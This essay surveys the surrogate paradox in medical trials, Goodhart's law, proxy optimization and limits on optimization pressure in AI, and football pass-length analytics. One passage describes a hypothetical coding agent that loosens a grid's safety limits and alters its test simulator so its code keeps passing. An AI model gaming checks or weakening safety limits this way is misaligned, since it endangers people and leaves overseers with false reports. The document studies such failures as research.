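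A high state now raises the recovery rate by an average of 0.4 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22 percentage points across all patients. The drug still reduces recoveries, from 46% to 44%, because it raises the state only in the patients whom a high state harms. Prentice's criterion holds, since 50% of patients with low readings and 40% of those with high readings recover in both arms. The trial would mislead someone who had experimented on the state itself and found the average benefit of 22 points, but not someone who relied on the correlation, because high readings go with worse results.

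Chen and colleagues therefore define a *consistent surrogate* as one that avoids the paradox. Writing ACE for the average causal effect of one thing on another, the requirement is roughly:

if ACE(T → S) ≥ 0 and ACE(S → Y) ≥ 0, then ACE(T → Y) ≥ 0

This excludes the paradox by definition, so the real work is in finding out when it holds.

A good average can also hide harm to individuals, so a guarantee about the average is of little use when a constraint is meant to prevent rare disasters. Ma and colleagues construct a population in which the treatment never lowers anyone's surrogate and a higher surrogate never harms anyone. The treatment improves the outcome by 3 percentage points on average, but 23.5% of people do worse with it. They mention warfarin as a possible real case, because it prevents strokes but can cause fatal bleeding in some patients. Of the existing criteria they examine,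 only strong surrogacy with a two-valued state excludes this *individual surrogate paradox* without further assumptions.

### Three conditions that exclude the average paradox

VanderWeele reduced the danger to three questions, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists. Could the treatment directly harm the outcome? Could confounding explain the association between surrogate and outcome? Could the treatment change the surrogate in people other than those whom the surrogate helps? The harmful action, the first trial and the second trial are examples of these three problems.

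There are also formal conditions. Parast, Cai and Tian used three in 2024 for a rank-based method of evaluating surrogates in small trials, which Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, extend to several trials. Let f₁(s) be the average outcome among treated people with state s, and f₀(s) the average among untreated people with the same state. Written in terms of averages, the conditions are:

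1. P(S₁ > s) ≥ P(S₀ > s) for every s: the treatment shifts the whole distribution of the state upwards, or at least never downwards.
2. f₀(s) never falls as s rises: without the treatment, a higher state goes with outcomes at least as good.
3. f₁(s) ≥ f₀(s) for every s: at the same state, treated people do at least as well as untreated people.

Together they guarantee that the treatment doesn't make the average outcome worse:

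E[Y₁] = E[f₁(S₁)] ≥ E[f₀(S₁)] ≥ E[f₀(S₀)] = E[Y₀]

The first inequality uses condition 3, and the second uses conditions 1 and 2. The first trial above meets conditions 1 and 2 but fails condition 3, because recovery at a high state falls from 80% to 70%. The second trial fails condition 2.

None of these conditions requires S to cause Y. Researchers can check all three in a randomized trial that measured both S and Y, but they can check only condition 1 in a later study that measures just the surrogate. Hsiao and colleagues object more generally that such conditions can be verified only in the old study, and that they protect the new one only if f₁ and f₀ stay the same, which is unlikely.

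Condition 3 is the important one for enforcement. It means that cases that reach the state because of the rule do at least as well as cases that would have reached it anyway. The possession rule in the football league fails this condition badly, but nobody could have observed that before the rule took effect.

### When "set the state" has no single effect

The criteria so far treat T as one definite action. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) question whether that makes sense for a state such as body weight. Studies of obesity and mortality compare people with different body mass indexes (BMIs) as though BMI were a treatment. These comparisons have a causal meaning only if an assumption called *consistency* holds, under which a person observed at X = x has the outcome they would have had if someone had set X to x. Hernán and Taubman argue that this assumption fails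 for BMI. People reach a BMI of 20 in different ways, which usually aren't recorded and could carry different risks, so the outcome of setting a person's BMI to 20 could depend on how it was done.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that the effect of a state and the effect of a method for reaching it are separate quantities. P(death | do(obesity = x)) refers to an imaginary minimal intervention on obesity alone. This effect is worth knowing even if no one can carry out the intervention. If smoking had no effect on cancer, for example, higher cigarette taxes wouldn't reduce it, and nobody would have to test each tax to find out. A car's tyre pressure affects how bumpy the ride is, although nobody can change the pressure without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air.

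Pearl seems right that such effects exist and are useful. However, Pearl also agrees that the probability of death will generally depend on whether people change their weight by diet or by exercise, and suggests a separate symbol, doₐ(X = x), for reaching x by means a. Someone who imposes a constraint and leaves the method open needs the values for doₐ. If π(a) is the share of agents that use method a, the result of the rule is a weighted average:

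P(Y | rule) = Σₐ π(a) × P(Y | doₐ(X = x))

Enforcing a constraint can change the values of π(a) from those in past cases. Suppose an employer's records show that staff who lowered their BMI to 25 die less often than otherwise similar colleagues who stayed heavier. Of those who reached 25, 90% exercised, which prevents 3 deaths per 1,000 people a year. The other 10% smoked to suppress their appetite, which causes 5 extra deaths per 1,000. (The figures are invented.) The average is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2 deaths prevented per 1,000.

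The employer now offers a large bonus to anyone who reaches 25. Staff can get there by exercising for several hours a week or by smoking, which takes no extra time. If half of them exercise and half smoke, exercise prevents 1.5 deaths per 1,000 and smoking causes 2.5, for a net increase of one. If all of them smoke, there are five extra deaths per 1,000. The rule becomes harmful once more than 37.5% of the staff smoke instead of exercising.

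This example has no confounder. The employer's estimate of 2.2 was correct for the average effect in past cases, and a randomized trial would have produced the same estimate if its participants had chosen exercise and smoking in the same proportions as before. An optimizer looks for the easiest method, so those proportions are a poor guide to what it will choose. The employer therefore needs evidence of the effect of each method the optimizer could plausibly use, and can reduce the amount of evidence needed by forbidding some of them.

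### How large a departure can a surrogate survive?

Since the relationship between surrogate and outcome will rarely stay exactly the same, Hsiao and colleagues estimate how much it could change before the paradox becomes likely. They start with Study A, which measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and Study B, which measured only the surrogate. They estimate f₁ and f₀ from Study A, generate several hundred random variations on these curves, and apply each pair of curves to the surrogate readings in Study B. Each pair gives one possible value of Δ, the treatment's effect on the outcome that Study B did not measure.

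They call the share of these effects below zero the *resilience probability*, P(Δ < 0). This is the estimated chance of the paradox, so a low value is good despite the name. The *resilience bound* is a pessimistic estimate of the effect, such as the value that 90% of the simulated effects exceed. This bound depends on how much the curves are assumed to vary, and the *resilience set* contains the assumptions under which it stays at or above zero.

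They applied the method to two trials that compared three-drug with two-drug treatment for HIV. The surrogate was the change in CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus. Study A had 830 patients and Study B had 352. The estimated chance of the paradox was 1.4%, with a standard error about as large.

That figure depends on how far the simulated curves may stray. Hsiao and colleagues had to choose this limit, because one earlier study isn't enough to estimate how much such curves differ between studies. They show that the effects from their main type of random curve follow a normal distribution. Under that distribution, curves that strayed twice as far would raise the chance of the paradox from 1.4% to about 14%. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) removes this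 arbitrary choice by using the differences between several completed studies to estimate how much variation to expect.

Both methods treat the new study's curves as random variations around those from earlier studies. This is reasonable when the new trial is much like the earlier ones. It is less reasonable when an optimizer has searched for ways to raise the surrogate, because the search may favour those that don't help the outcome. The one it finds is then more like a selected bad case than a random draw, so 1.4% could be far too low.

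Another method deals with worst cases directly, though only for one kind of uncertainty. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, start from the fact that a trial never observes the same patient both with and without treatment. It therefore can't show whether the patients whose surrogate improved are also the ones whose outcome improved. Let Δ_S and Δ_Y be the treatment's effects on one patient's surrogate and outcome. Predicting Δ_Y as β × Δ_S, instead of predicting zero for everybody, reduces the mean squared error by:

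R(β) = 2β × E(Δ_S × Δ_Y) − β² × E(Δ_S²)

Setting β = 0 ignores the surrogate and makes R zero. In the second invented trial, E(Δ_S × Δ_Y) is 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02, so any positive β makes predictions worse than ignoring the surrogate. Real data leave this expectation uncertain. Liu and colleagues consider a range of ways the two sets of potential results could be related, find the lowest R for each β, and choose the β whose lowest R is highest. If the data can't rule out that the two effects point in opposite directions, β shrinks towards zero.

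They tested this on kidney disease, using the 18-month change in filtration rate, a measure of kidney function, as a surrogate for the two-year change. They learned β from each of three trials in turn and used it to predict the effect in a fourth trial of 255 patients, where the directly measured effect was 1.66. For comparison, they made predictions under the usual assumption that a patient's results with and without treatment are independent.

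| Trial used for learning | Patients | Worst-case surrogacy (0 to 1) | Robust prediction | Prediction assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD-A | 584 | 0.28 | 2.34 | 2.33 |
| DAPA-CKD | 4,041 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| ALTITUDE | 8,150 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.88 |

Five of the six predictions have a standard error larger than the prediction itself, so these results are too imprecise to rank the methods. The zeros in the last row are more informative, because this surrogate is the same measurement as the outcome, taken six months earlier, and the largest trial still gave no guaranteed support for relying on it. Liu and colleagues stress that such a result doesn't show the surrogate is bad. A positive result also doesn't by itself rule out the ordinary surrogate paradox, which concerns average effects, but they give extra conditions that rule it out.

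### Would this standard forbid rules that work?

The most serious objection is that hardly any useful rule could meet these requirements. Lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, yet blood pressure probably isn't a strong surrogate, because different drug classes have effects that it doesn't reflect. Pearl remarks that blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ by Hernán and Taubman's standard. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that high blood pressure and high cholesterol could no longer count as causes under that standard, although treating them as causes has served epidemiology well.

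The checks are also hard to carry out when they would be most useful, because conditions 2 and 3 require data on outcomes, and a study with those data doesn't need a surrogate. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a surrogate can fail one of them and still be safe. Hsiao and Parast acknowledge that researchers have little practical guidance on what to conclude when a condition fails. Hsiao and colleagues say that people generally worry less about rejecting a treatment that works than about accepting one that harms, although patients may die waiting for a treatment that was wrongly rejected.

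Some conditions are testable. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) derives conditions that involve only observed data. The requirement can also be much weaker than strong surrogacy. In the formula ab + c, the side effect c can be nonzero as long as it doesn't cancel the benefit ab. Blood pressure meets this weaker requirement, and researchers never had to separate ab from c because their trials measured the total.

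Under this reply, a surrogate still needs evidence about interventions but doesn't have to meet a formal criterion in full, which seems the right compromise. The same reasoning leads to an experiment that needs none of the criteria, in which researchers impose the rule on a random half of the agents, let them comply however they like, and compare the outcomes that matter in the two halves. The result accounts for side effects, confounding and the agents' own choice of method. It applies to the methods they find during the experiment, but an agent that searches harder may find others.

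## The case for limiting how hard the optimizer pushes

If an agent can find worse ways to comply by searching harder, one remedy is to limit how hard it searches. On this view, almost any imperfect measure is useful under weak optimization but becomes dangerous when optimization is strong, so the limit matters more than the choice of measure. *Optimization pressure* is how far a search or training process moves behaviour from its starting point in pursuit of a score.

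*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimization, by stopping training early with a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they don't know how the errors in their measure behave at the extremes and can't tell in advance when further optimization will start to do harm.

### A constraint compared with an objective

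A constraint already looks like a limit of this kind, because it demands enough of a state and no more. Suppose an optimizer chooses behaviour x to maximize its own score U(x), subject to S(x) ≥ c. If U and S are smooth, the best permitted behaviour normally satisfies two equations:

∇U(x) + λ∇S(x) = 0

λ × (S(x) − c) = 0

Here ∇ gives the direction and rate of steepest increase, and λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is zero or positive. If the optimizer would have gone past c without the constraint, S(x) − c is positive, so λ must be zero. The first equation then reduces to the condition for maximizing U alone, and the constraint has no effect. If the constraint binds, the optimizer stops at c, and the first equation is the condition for maximizing U + λS. The constraint therefore acts locally like an extra objective with weight λ.

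For example, let the agent's score be −(s − 3)², which is highest when the state s is 3. A threshold of 2 changes nothing. A threshold of 5 moves the agent to 5, with λ = 4, and so does a bonus of 4 points per unit of s. The threshold and the bonus come apart when the state becomes cheaper or more expensive to raise:

| Agent's own score | State under a bonus of 4 per unit | State under a threshold of 5 | λ under the threshold |
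|---|---|---|---|
| −(s − 3)² | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| −(s − 3)² / 4 (cheaper to raise) | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| −4(s − 3)² (more expensive to raise) | 3.5 | 5 | 16 |

When the state is easy to raise, an agent with a bonus raises it to 11, which may be far outside anything in the data, while an agent with a threshold stops at 5. When the state is hard to raise, an agent with a bonus mostly gives up, but one with a threshold has to sacrifice whatever it takes to reach 5. The multiplier λ also measures the incentive to cheat. An agent that finds an effortless way to raise the measured state by a small amount can reduce its real effort by the same amount, and gains about λ points per unit.

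Rewarding an intermediate state without a threshold can be disastrous even if the reward is small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) models an agent that spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. To reach a valuable goal, it must pass through an intermediate state worth −1, and afterwards it returns to the common state. If the goal is worth 20 and a full cycle takes 100 steps, with one step in the intermediate state and one at the goal, the agent averages (20 − 1)/100 = 0.19 per step.

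Now suppose a designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. Under the new reward, the full cycle earns 21/100 = 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, so the agent stays there and never reaches the goal. Its average under the true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues show that common methods of learning rewards from human choices can produce this mistake, because people often choose a state for what they expect to follow from it.

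A sensibly set threshold does better here. Suppose the agent maximizes the true reward but must spend at least 1% of its steps in the intermediate state. The normal cycle already satisfies this, so nothing changes. If the minimum is 50% instead, the agent's best possible reward is about −0.40 per step. This comparison favors constraints, because a real agent's own score is usually an imperfect measure too.

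### Selecting high states and setting them

The effect of a stricter threshold is easiest to calculate when state and outcome are jointly normal. Suppose their correlation is 0.5 and both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. Among cases whose state is above c, the average state is φ(c)/(1 − Φ(c)), where φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at c and 1 − Φ(c) is the share of cases above c. The average outcome among these cases is half the average state.

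| Threshold | Cases that pass | Average state | Average outcome | Correlation among cases that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.53 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.37 | 1.19 | 0.19 |

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* proves that with normal distributions, as the threshold rises, the expected outcome grows roughly in proportion to it, even though the correlation among the remaining cases goes to zero. The paper calls this the *benign* case. A weak correlation among strictly selected cases is therefore not in itself a reason to relax the rule.

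These gains come from selecting cases. An agent could instead set the state to 2.37 in every case. If the correlation comes entirely from a common cause, the average outcome then stays at zero. If each unit of the state adds 0.2 to the outcome and a common cause accounts for the rest of the correlation, the average outcome rises by 0.47 instead of 1.19.

This is a serious problem for the idea that any imperfect measure is usable under weak pressure. Weak pressure achieves no more than strong pressure if the state has no effect on the outcome, and if raising the state does harm, as forced possession did in the football league, weak pressure still does harm, only less. Limiting the pressure can't replace evidence that raising the state helps. The theorems that follow are most relevant when we have that evidence and need to decide how hard to push.

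### Why the outcome can fall as the threshold rises

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study measures that equal the goal G plus an independent error. How G changes as the threshold m rises depends on how quickly large errors become rare (the error's tail).

To see why, suppose G is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A worthless case (G = 0) passes only if its error is at least m, while a perfect case (G = 1) needs an error of at least m − 1. The threshold is useful to the extent that perfect cases pass more often than worthless ones. For three kinds of error, they are this many times as likely to pass:

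| Error | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7.0 | 110 | 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, density falling as x^−3.5 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

With normal errors, the stricter the threshold, the more sharply it separates good cases from bad ones. With exponential errors, the advantage of a perfect case never changes, and once m is above 1, the average goal stays at 0.58 however strict the rule becomes. With power-law errors, the advantage disappears as the threshold rises. The average goal among cases that pass is 0.64 at a threshold of 2, 0.55 at 5 and 0.52 at 10, approaching 0.5, the average without selection. At very high thresholds, almost every case that passes does so because of a very large error, and worthless cases have such errors as often as perfect ones.

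For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how narrowly to select. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half of cases. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. In the normal example, by contrast, selecting the top 2.3% was a good choice with a correlation of only 0.5.

In the power-law example, a very strict threshold wastes effort but leaves the average goal no lower than it would be without a rule. The average can fall below that level only if the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest error tails. The error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the expected goal falls without limit as the threshold rises.

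The "strong, weak and benign" paper gives another example, in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is close to its minimum of zero. Without selection, the goal averages 1. When the measure is above a high threshold m, the goal averages about 1/m^(b−1), where b measures how quickly large errors become rare. For m = 10, that is 0.01 if b = 3 and 0.001 if b = 4. The lighter tail is more harmful in this example, so the harm depends on whether the behaviours that inflate the measure most also do the most damage, as well as on the tail.

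El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a case where this may happen. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards what they have already seen, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the true goal have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measure scores 986 on the true goal, while the best version scores 56,539. The simulation is very simple, but it shows that a strong optimizer can choose a poor option even when the measure correlates well with the true goal overall.

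### What the measure leaves out

A measure can also fail because it omits something valuable that competes for resources with what it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several valuable attributes and a limit on how much of everything is possible at once. A robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. If the process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise an included one.

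Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the values start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The system first uses the spare capacity, then takes resources equally from diversity and well-being. The total peaks at 20, when all four values are 5, and then falls. If the lowest possible value is 0, the system ends with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at 0, a total of 14.1.

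Requiring revenue and engagement to meet a threshold would take less from diversity and well-being than maximizing them would. If the two must add up to at least 10, all four attributes can still be 5. If they must add up to at least 14, there is room for only about 1 each of diversity and well-being, which brings the total for all four attributes to about 16. Neither threshold protects diversity and well-being from whatever else the system is trying to maximize.

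Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when the loss can be made arbitrarily large. Their condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is *compact*, which here means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. The set includes states that violate the lower limits on the attributes. When the condition holds, and the lower limit of an attribute the proxy omits is low enough, maximizing the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level.

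Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lower limit may not be low enough to cause harm. Neth's example has two good things, x and y, both at least 0, with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and true utility x + y. Maximizing x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers utility from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started at (3, 3) but raises it from 4 to 4.25 for someone who started at (2, 2), and the compactness condition holds in both cases. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, although proxies can clearly fail for those functions too.

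In its place, Neth proposes two conditions about balance:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every best possible state, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never leads to the best state.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing.

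The starting point (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, but (2, 2) doesn't. Actual Balance is the more useful condition for choosing a constraint, because people can discuss it without writing down a complete utility function. They only need to ask whether the rule leaves out something whose complete loss would outweigh any gain on the measure. For most serious uses of AI, the answer is probably yes. But these results describe the end of optimization and don't show how soon the harm begins. Neth concludes that using proxies may be fine if nobody optimizes too hard.

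### How much pressure a poor proxy can bear

A later paper by Marklund's group includes the amount of pressure in the model. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, first consider a highly capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy for good outcomes. Under their assumptions, avoiding catastrophe would require the designer to supply a prohibitive amount of information about what they want. For an agent that maintains software, they suggest millions or billions of terabytes. They then limit the agent by choosing a distribution P over plans that maximizes

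λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is a default distribution of plans that uses no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and λ is the optimization pressure. According to the paper's "Goldilocks' Law", however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of pressure will make the agent do better than the default.

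An invented example shows how narrow the useful range can be. Half of the default plans are useless, with a proxy score and true value of 0. Nearly all the others are useful, scoring 1 on both. One plan in a million scores 10 on the proxy but has a true value of −100. The formula multiplies each plan's default probability by e^(λ × proxy score), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Pressure λ | Useful plans | Catastrophic plans | Average proxy score | Average true value |
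|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.01% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 72% | 1.2% | 0.84 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 99% | 9.9 | −99 |

The average proxy score rises throughout, so someone watching only the proxy would see no reason to stop. Marklund and colleagues prove that a useful combination of proxy and pressure exists, but they don't prove that every proxy has a useful level of pressure, and they provide no way to find the combination. Their result supports limiting pressure in principle, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether λ should be 0.5 or 1.

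Another way to limit the optimizer is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the default plans by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the very best. With q = 10% in the example above, it almost always picks a useful plan and picks the catastrophic one at most once in 100,000 tries, for an average true value of 0.999. A maximizer would pick the catastrophic plan every time. A quantilizer can make any kind of plan at most 1/q times as common as it was among the defaults, which is ten times here. This bound gives little protection if catastrophic plans are already common among the defaults, and it also applies to rare good plans. If one default plan in a million would cure a disease, the same quantilizer finds it at most once in 100,000 tries.

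### Where to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for when to stop optimising. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The paper describes the agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the true reward are both linear in these frequencies, so each has a fixed direction in which it increases fastest.

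While the agent is inside the solid, it can move straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, this raises the true reward too. When the agent reaches a face, it has to slide along the surface in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and the true reward may fall in that direction. The agent may hit many faces before it reaches the best point for the proxy, and each change of direction brings a new risk that the true reward will fall.

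Suppose an agent divides at most one unit of time between two tasks, spending x on one and y on the other. The proxy is 2x + y and the true reward is x + 2y, so the angle between them is about 37°. Starting from (0, 0), the agent moves in the direction (2, 1) until it runs out of time at (2/3, 1/3), where the true reward is 1.33. It can then raise the proxy only by moving time from the second task to the first. It ends at (1, 0), where the proxy has risen from 1.67 to 2 and the true reward has fallen to 1.

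Karwowski and colleagues stop the agent when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

sin(θ) × ‖R₁‖

where θ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward, and ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's vector. In the example, this limit is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. On the way to (2/3, 1/3) the proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance, so the agent continues. Along the edge it would gain only 0.71, so it stops with a true reward of 1.33.

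The rule has to allow for every true reward within the angle θ. Suppose the true reward were 2.2x − 0.4y, which is also about 37° from the proxy but on the other side. Sliding along the edge would have raised the true reward from 1.33 to 2.2. The agent would still stop at (2/3, 1/3), because it can't tell the two cases apart, and would lose 39% of the achievable reward.

In experiments on small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, Karwowski and colleagues varied the size of the world, the rewards and the optimization pressure, producing 30,400 data points. They made proxies by blending the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Their stopping rule prevented all of these drops, but the average loss of reward from using it was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the world.

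The 19.3% figure depends on how the proxies were built, so it isn't an estimate of how often real measures fail. Still, unlimited optimization was harmless in most of these worlds, and a designer who can't tell in advance which ones are dangerous has to accept the drawbacks of limiting optimization in all of them. The guarantee also requires a correct θ. If the true angle is larger than the designer assumed, the agent can do as badly as one with no stopping rule.

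The observed correlation used to choose a constraint isn't enough to calculate the angle θ. The angle compares what the proxy and the true reward would be for each policy the agent could follow, so it includes the effects of the agent's actions. The true angle might be more than 90°, in which case even the first step of optimization does harm.

### A familiar state reached in an unfamiliar way

A cautious rule-maker might set the threshold well inside the observed range, at a level many successful cases have reached. This limits how far the optimizer moves the state but not how it meets the threshold, so its behaviour may still be unlike anything in the data. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded based on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the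 safety limits that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing. A rule that allows no more outages than in a good year would still permit these changes, even though the grid has met that limit before.

This becomes more likely the harder the agent searches. Suppose that one in 1,000 ways of reaching the threshold is a loophole, which takes less effort than any legitimate method and ruins the outcome. With the same threshold, an agent that tries 10 ways at random and keeps the easiest will choose a loophole about 1% of the time. One that tries 1,000 will choose a loophole 63% of the time, and one that tries 10,000 almost always will. So although the constraint removes the agent's incentive to push the state past c, the agent still has an incentive to find the easiest way to reach c.

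We can limit how far behaviour moves, as well as how far the state moves. Quantilization and the KL penalty both limit behaviour, but a penalty on average distance can miss rare actions. Suppose an agent behaves as usual 99.9% of the time and takes a disastrous action the other 0.1%. If that action used to occur once in a million tries, it is now 1,000 times as common, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. When the proxy gives the action a huge reward, that reward easily outweighs such a small penalty. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* cites a proof that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy always has a very high proxy reward, a low penalty and a low true reward.

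### The price of holding back

If the measure is good, a limit gives up some improvement for little benefit. In the normal example, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 gives up more than a third of the improvement in the outcome. In the blood pressure trials, the reduction in risk was proportional to the reduction in pressure, so stopping early out of caution would have meant more strokes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the same drawback for AI. The promise of very capable systems is that they could do things people don't know how to do, and an agent that has to stay close to familiar behaviour is unlikely to do them.

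It would be better to build the best proxy available, optimize it, and stop only when the outcome starts to get worse, then look for a better proxy and start again. Neth calls this "chill optimization." It requires much less knowledge than the rule of Karwowski and colleagues, because someone only has to know whether the outcome is going up or down. It suits a public policy whose effects appear quickly and can be reversed.

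Neth points out that even this may be hard to know. Other events can make things worse while the optimizer is helping, or hide the harm it does, and some effects take a long time to appear. If the outcome is a rare disaster, stopping afterwards is too late. People then have to choose a limit in advance, and the argument that they can't locate the breaking point applies to that choice too. A strict limit makes sense where a mistake would be irreversible, but whoever sets it still has to decide how much benefit to give up without knowing how close the danger is.

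## Does enforcing a state bring the outcome? Evidence from sport

Coaches often take a rule from a correlation and then enforce it. Charles Reep, an accountant and Royal Air Force officer, began recording English football matches in 1950 and found that most goals came from moves of three passes or fewer. He was still giving this advice on the BBC in 1993: "Not more than three passes" (Paine and Sykes, *How One Man's Bad Math Helped Ruin Decades Of English Soccer*).

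### Three passes or fewer

Reep's figures don't support that advice. Get Goalside's *Analytics is older than you think* (2021) cites a history of football tactics that puts about 80% of his goals, but 91.5% of all his moves, at three passes or fewer. Dividing each share of goals by the matching share of moves gives the scoring rate relative to the average:

- Three passes or fewer: 80 / 91.5 = 0.87 times the average rate
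- Four passes or more: 20 / 8.5 = 2.35 times the average rate

Longer moves were therefore about 2.7 times as likely to end in a goal. Reep had worked out how many goals came from short moves, but a team needs to know how often short moves lead to goals. Most goals come from short moves mainly because most moves are short.

In 2005, Hughes and Franks made this correction with data from the 1990 and 1994 World Cups. They divided the number of goals from moves of each length by the number of such moves, and found that longer moves produced more goals per move. Longer moves also produced more shots, although a shot was more likely to go in after a short move. In the 1990 data, longer moves worked better for successful teams, but neither long nor short moves were clearly better for unsuccessful ones.

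Some writers later blamed Reep for decades of long-ball football in England. Get Goalside argues that this exaggerates his influence, because managers such as Stan Cullis of Wolverhampton Wanderers already believed in that style before Reep gave them numbers to support it.

In *Invalid Interpretation of Passing Sequence Data to Assess Team Performance in Football*, Pollard (2019) defends Reep, with whom he had written several papers. He mainly argues that one can't tell from the length of a move what the team was trying to do. A team that wants to make many passes usually loses the ball first, and these failures count as short moves. Even in the two World Cups that Hughes and Franks used, when most teams played some version of possession football, fewer than 20% of moves reached five passes.

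To see how much this can matter, suppose one team always tries to build long moves, another always plays directly, and each has 1,000 moves.

| | Moves of five or more passes | Shorter moves | All moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that builds | 6 goals in 200 (3%) | 4 goals in 800 (0.5%) | 10 goals in 1,000 |
| Team that plays directly | none | 12 goals in 1,000 (1.2%) | 12 goals in 1,000 |
| Both | 6 goals in 200 (3%) | 16 goals in 1,800 (0.9%) | 22 goals in 2,000 |

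In the combined record, long moves are more than three times as likely as short ones to produce a goal, yet the direct team scores more. A coach can tell players to try for five passes but can't make the moves succeed. So although Hughes and Franks corrected Reep's arithmetic, their correction doesn't show which instruction is better.

Pollard also says that Reep developed his style of play from a different analysis, a comparison of ways to move the ball from midfield towards the opponents' goal. Pollard and Reep later measured the *yield* of each method, which is the expected number of goals scored minus goals conceded per 1,000 attempts. The yield was 23.1 for a long forward pass and 11.1 for short passes only. This is better evidence than the length of moves because it compares players' choices. But players probably choose a long pass more often when a teammate has room to receive it,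 and a team ordered to play long would also have to do so when nobody was free.

Pollard also points to the success of little-known clubs such as Watford and Wimbledon, whose analysts advocated very direct play in the 1980s. These clubs enforced something like Reep's rule, so their results are stronger evidence than a correlation in match records. However, we would also need to know how many clubs tried the same thing and did not succeed.

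In *Reep Revisited*, Laidig repeated the analysis on 264,862 possessions from 2015 to 2018 in Major League Soccer (MLS), the top league in the United States and Canada. Moves of three passes or fewer made up 52% of possessions and produced just over 48% of goals. These shares were much closer than in Reep's data, partly because Laidig starts a new possession whenever a team recovers a rebound from its own shot, which creates many dangerous moves with no passes. Among moves that began in a team's own half, longer ones did better, but Laidig found no clear pattern for moves that began in front of the opponents' goal. Laidig warns that the data can't show what would have happened if players had been given different instructions, and suggests that clubs could learn more because they know what they told their players.

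### Possession across a season and in a single match

The opposite rule, that a team should keep the ball, appears to have much better support. *Possession in motion* (Allen, Taberner and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between average possession and points per game across five Premier League seasons. Manchester City, the most successful team, averaged 64% possession. *How important is ball possession in football* (Poli, Ravenel and Besson, 2019), from the Swiss research group CIES Football Observatory, covered 19,949 matches in 35 European leagues. The 70 champions in its data averaged 57% possession, and only seven had less than half. The study concludes that any ambitious team must be able to have the ball at least as much as its opponents.

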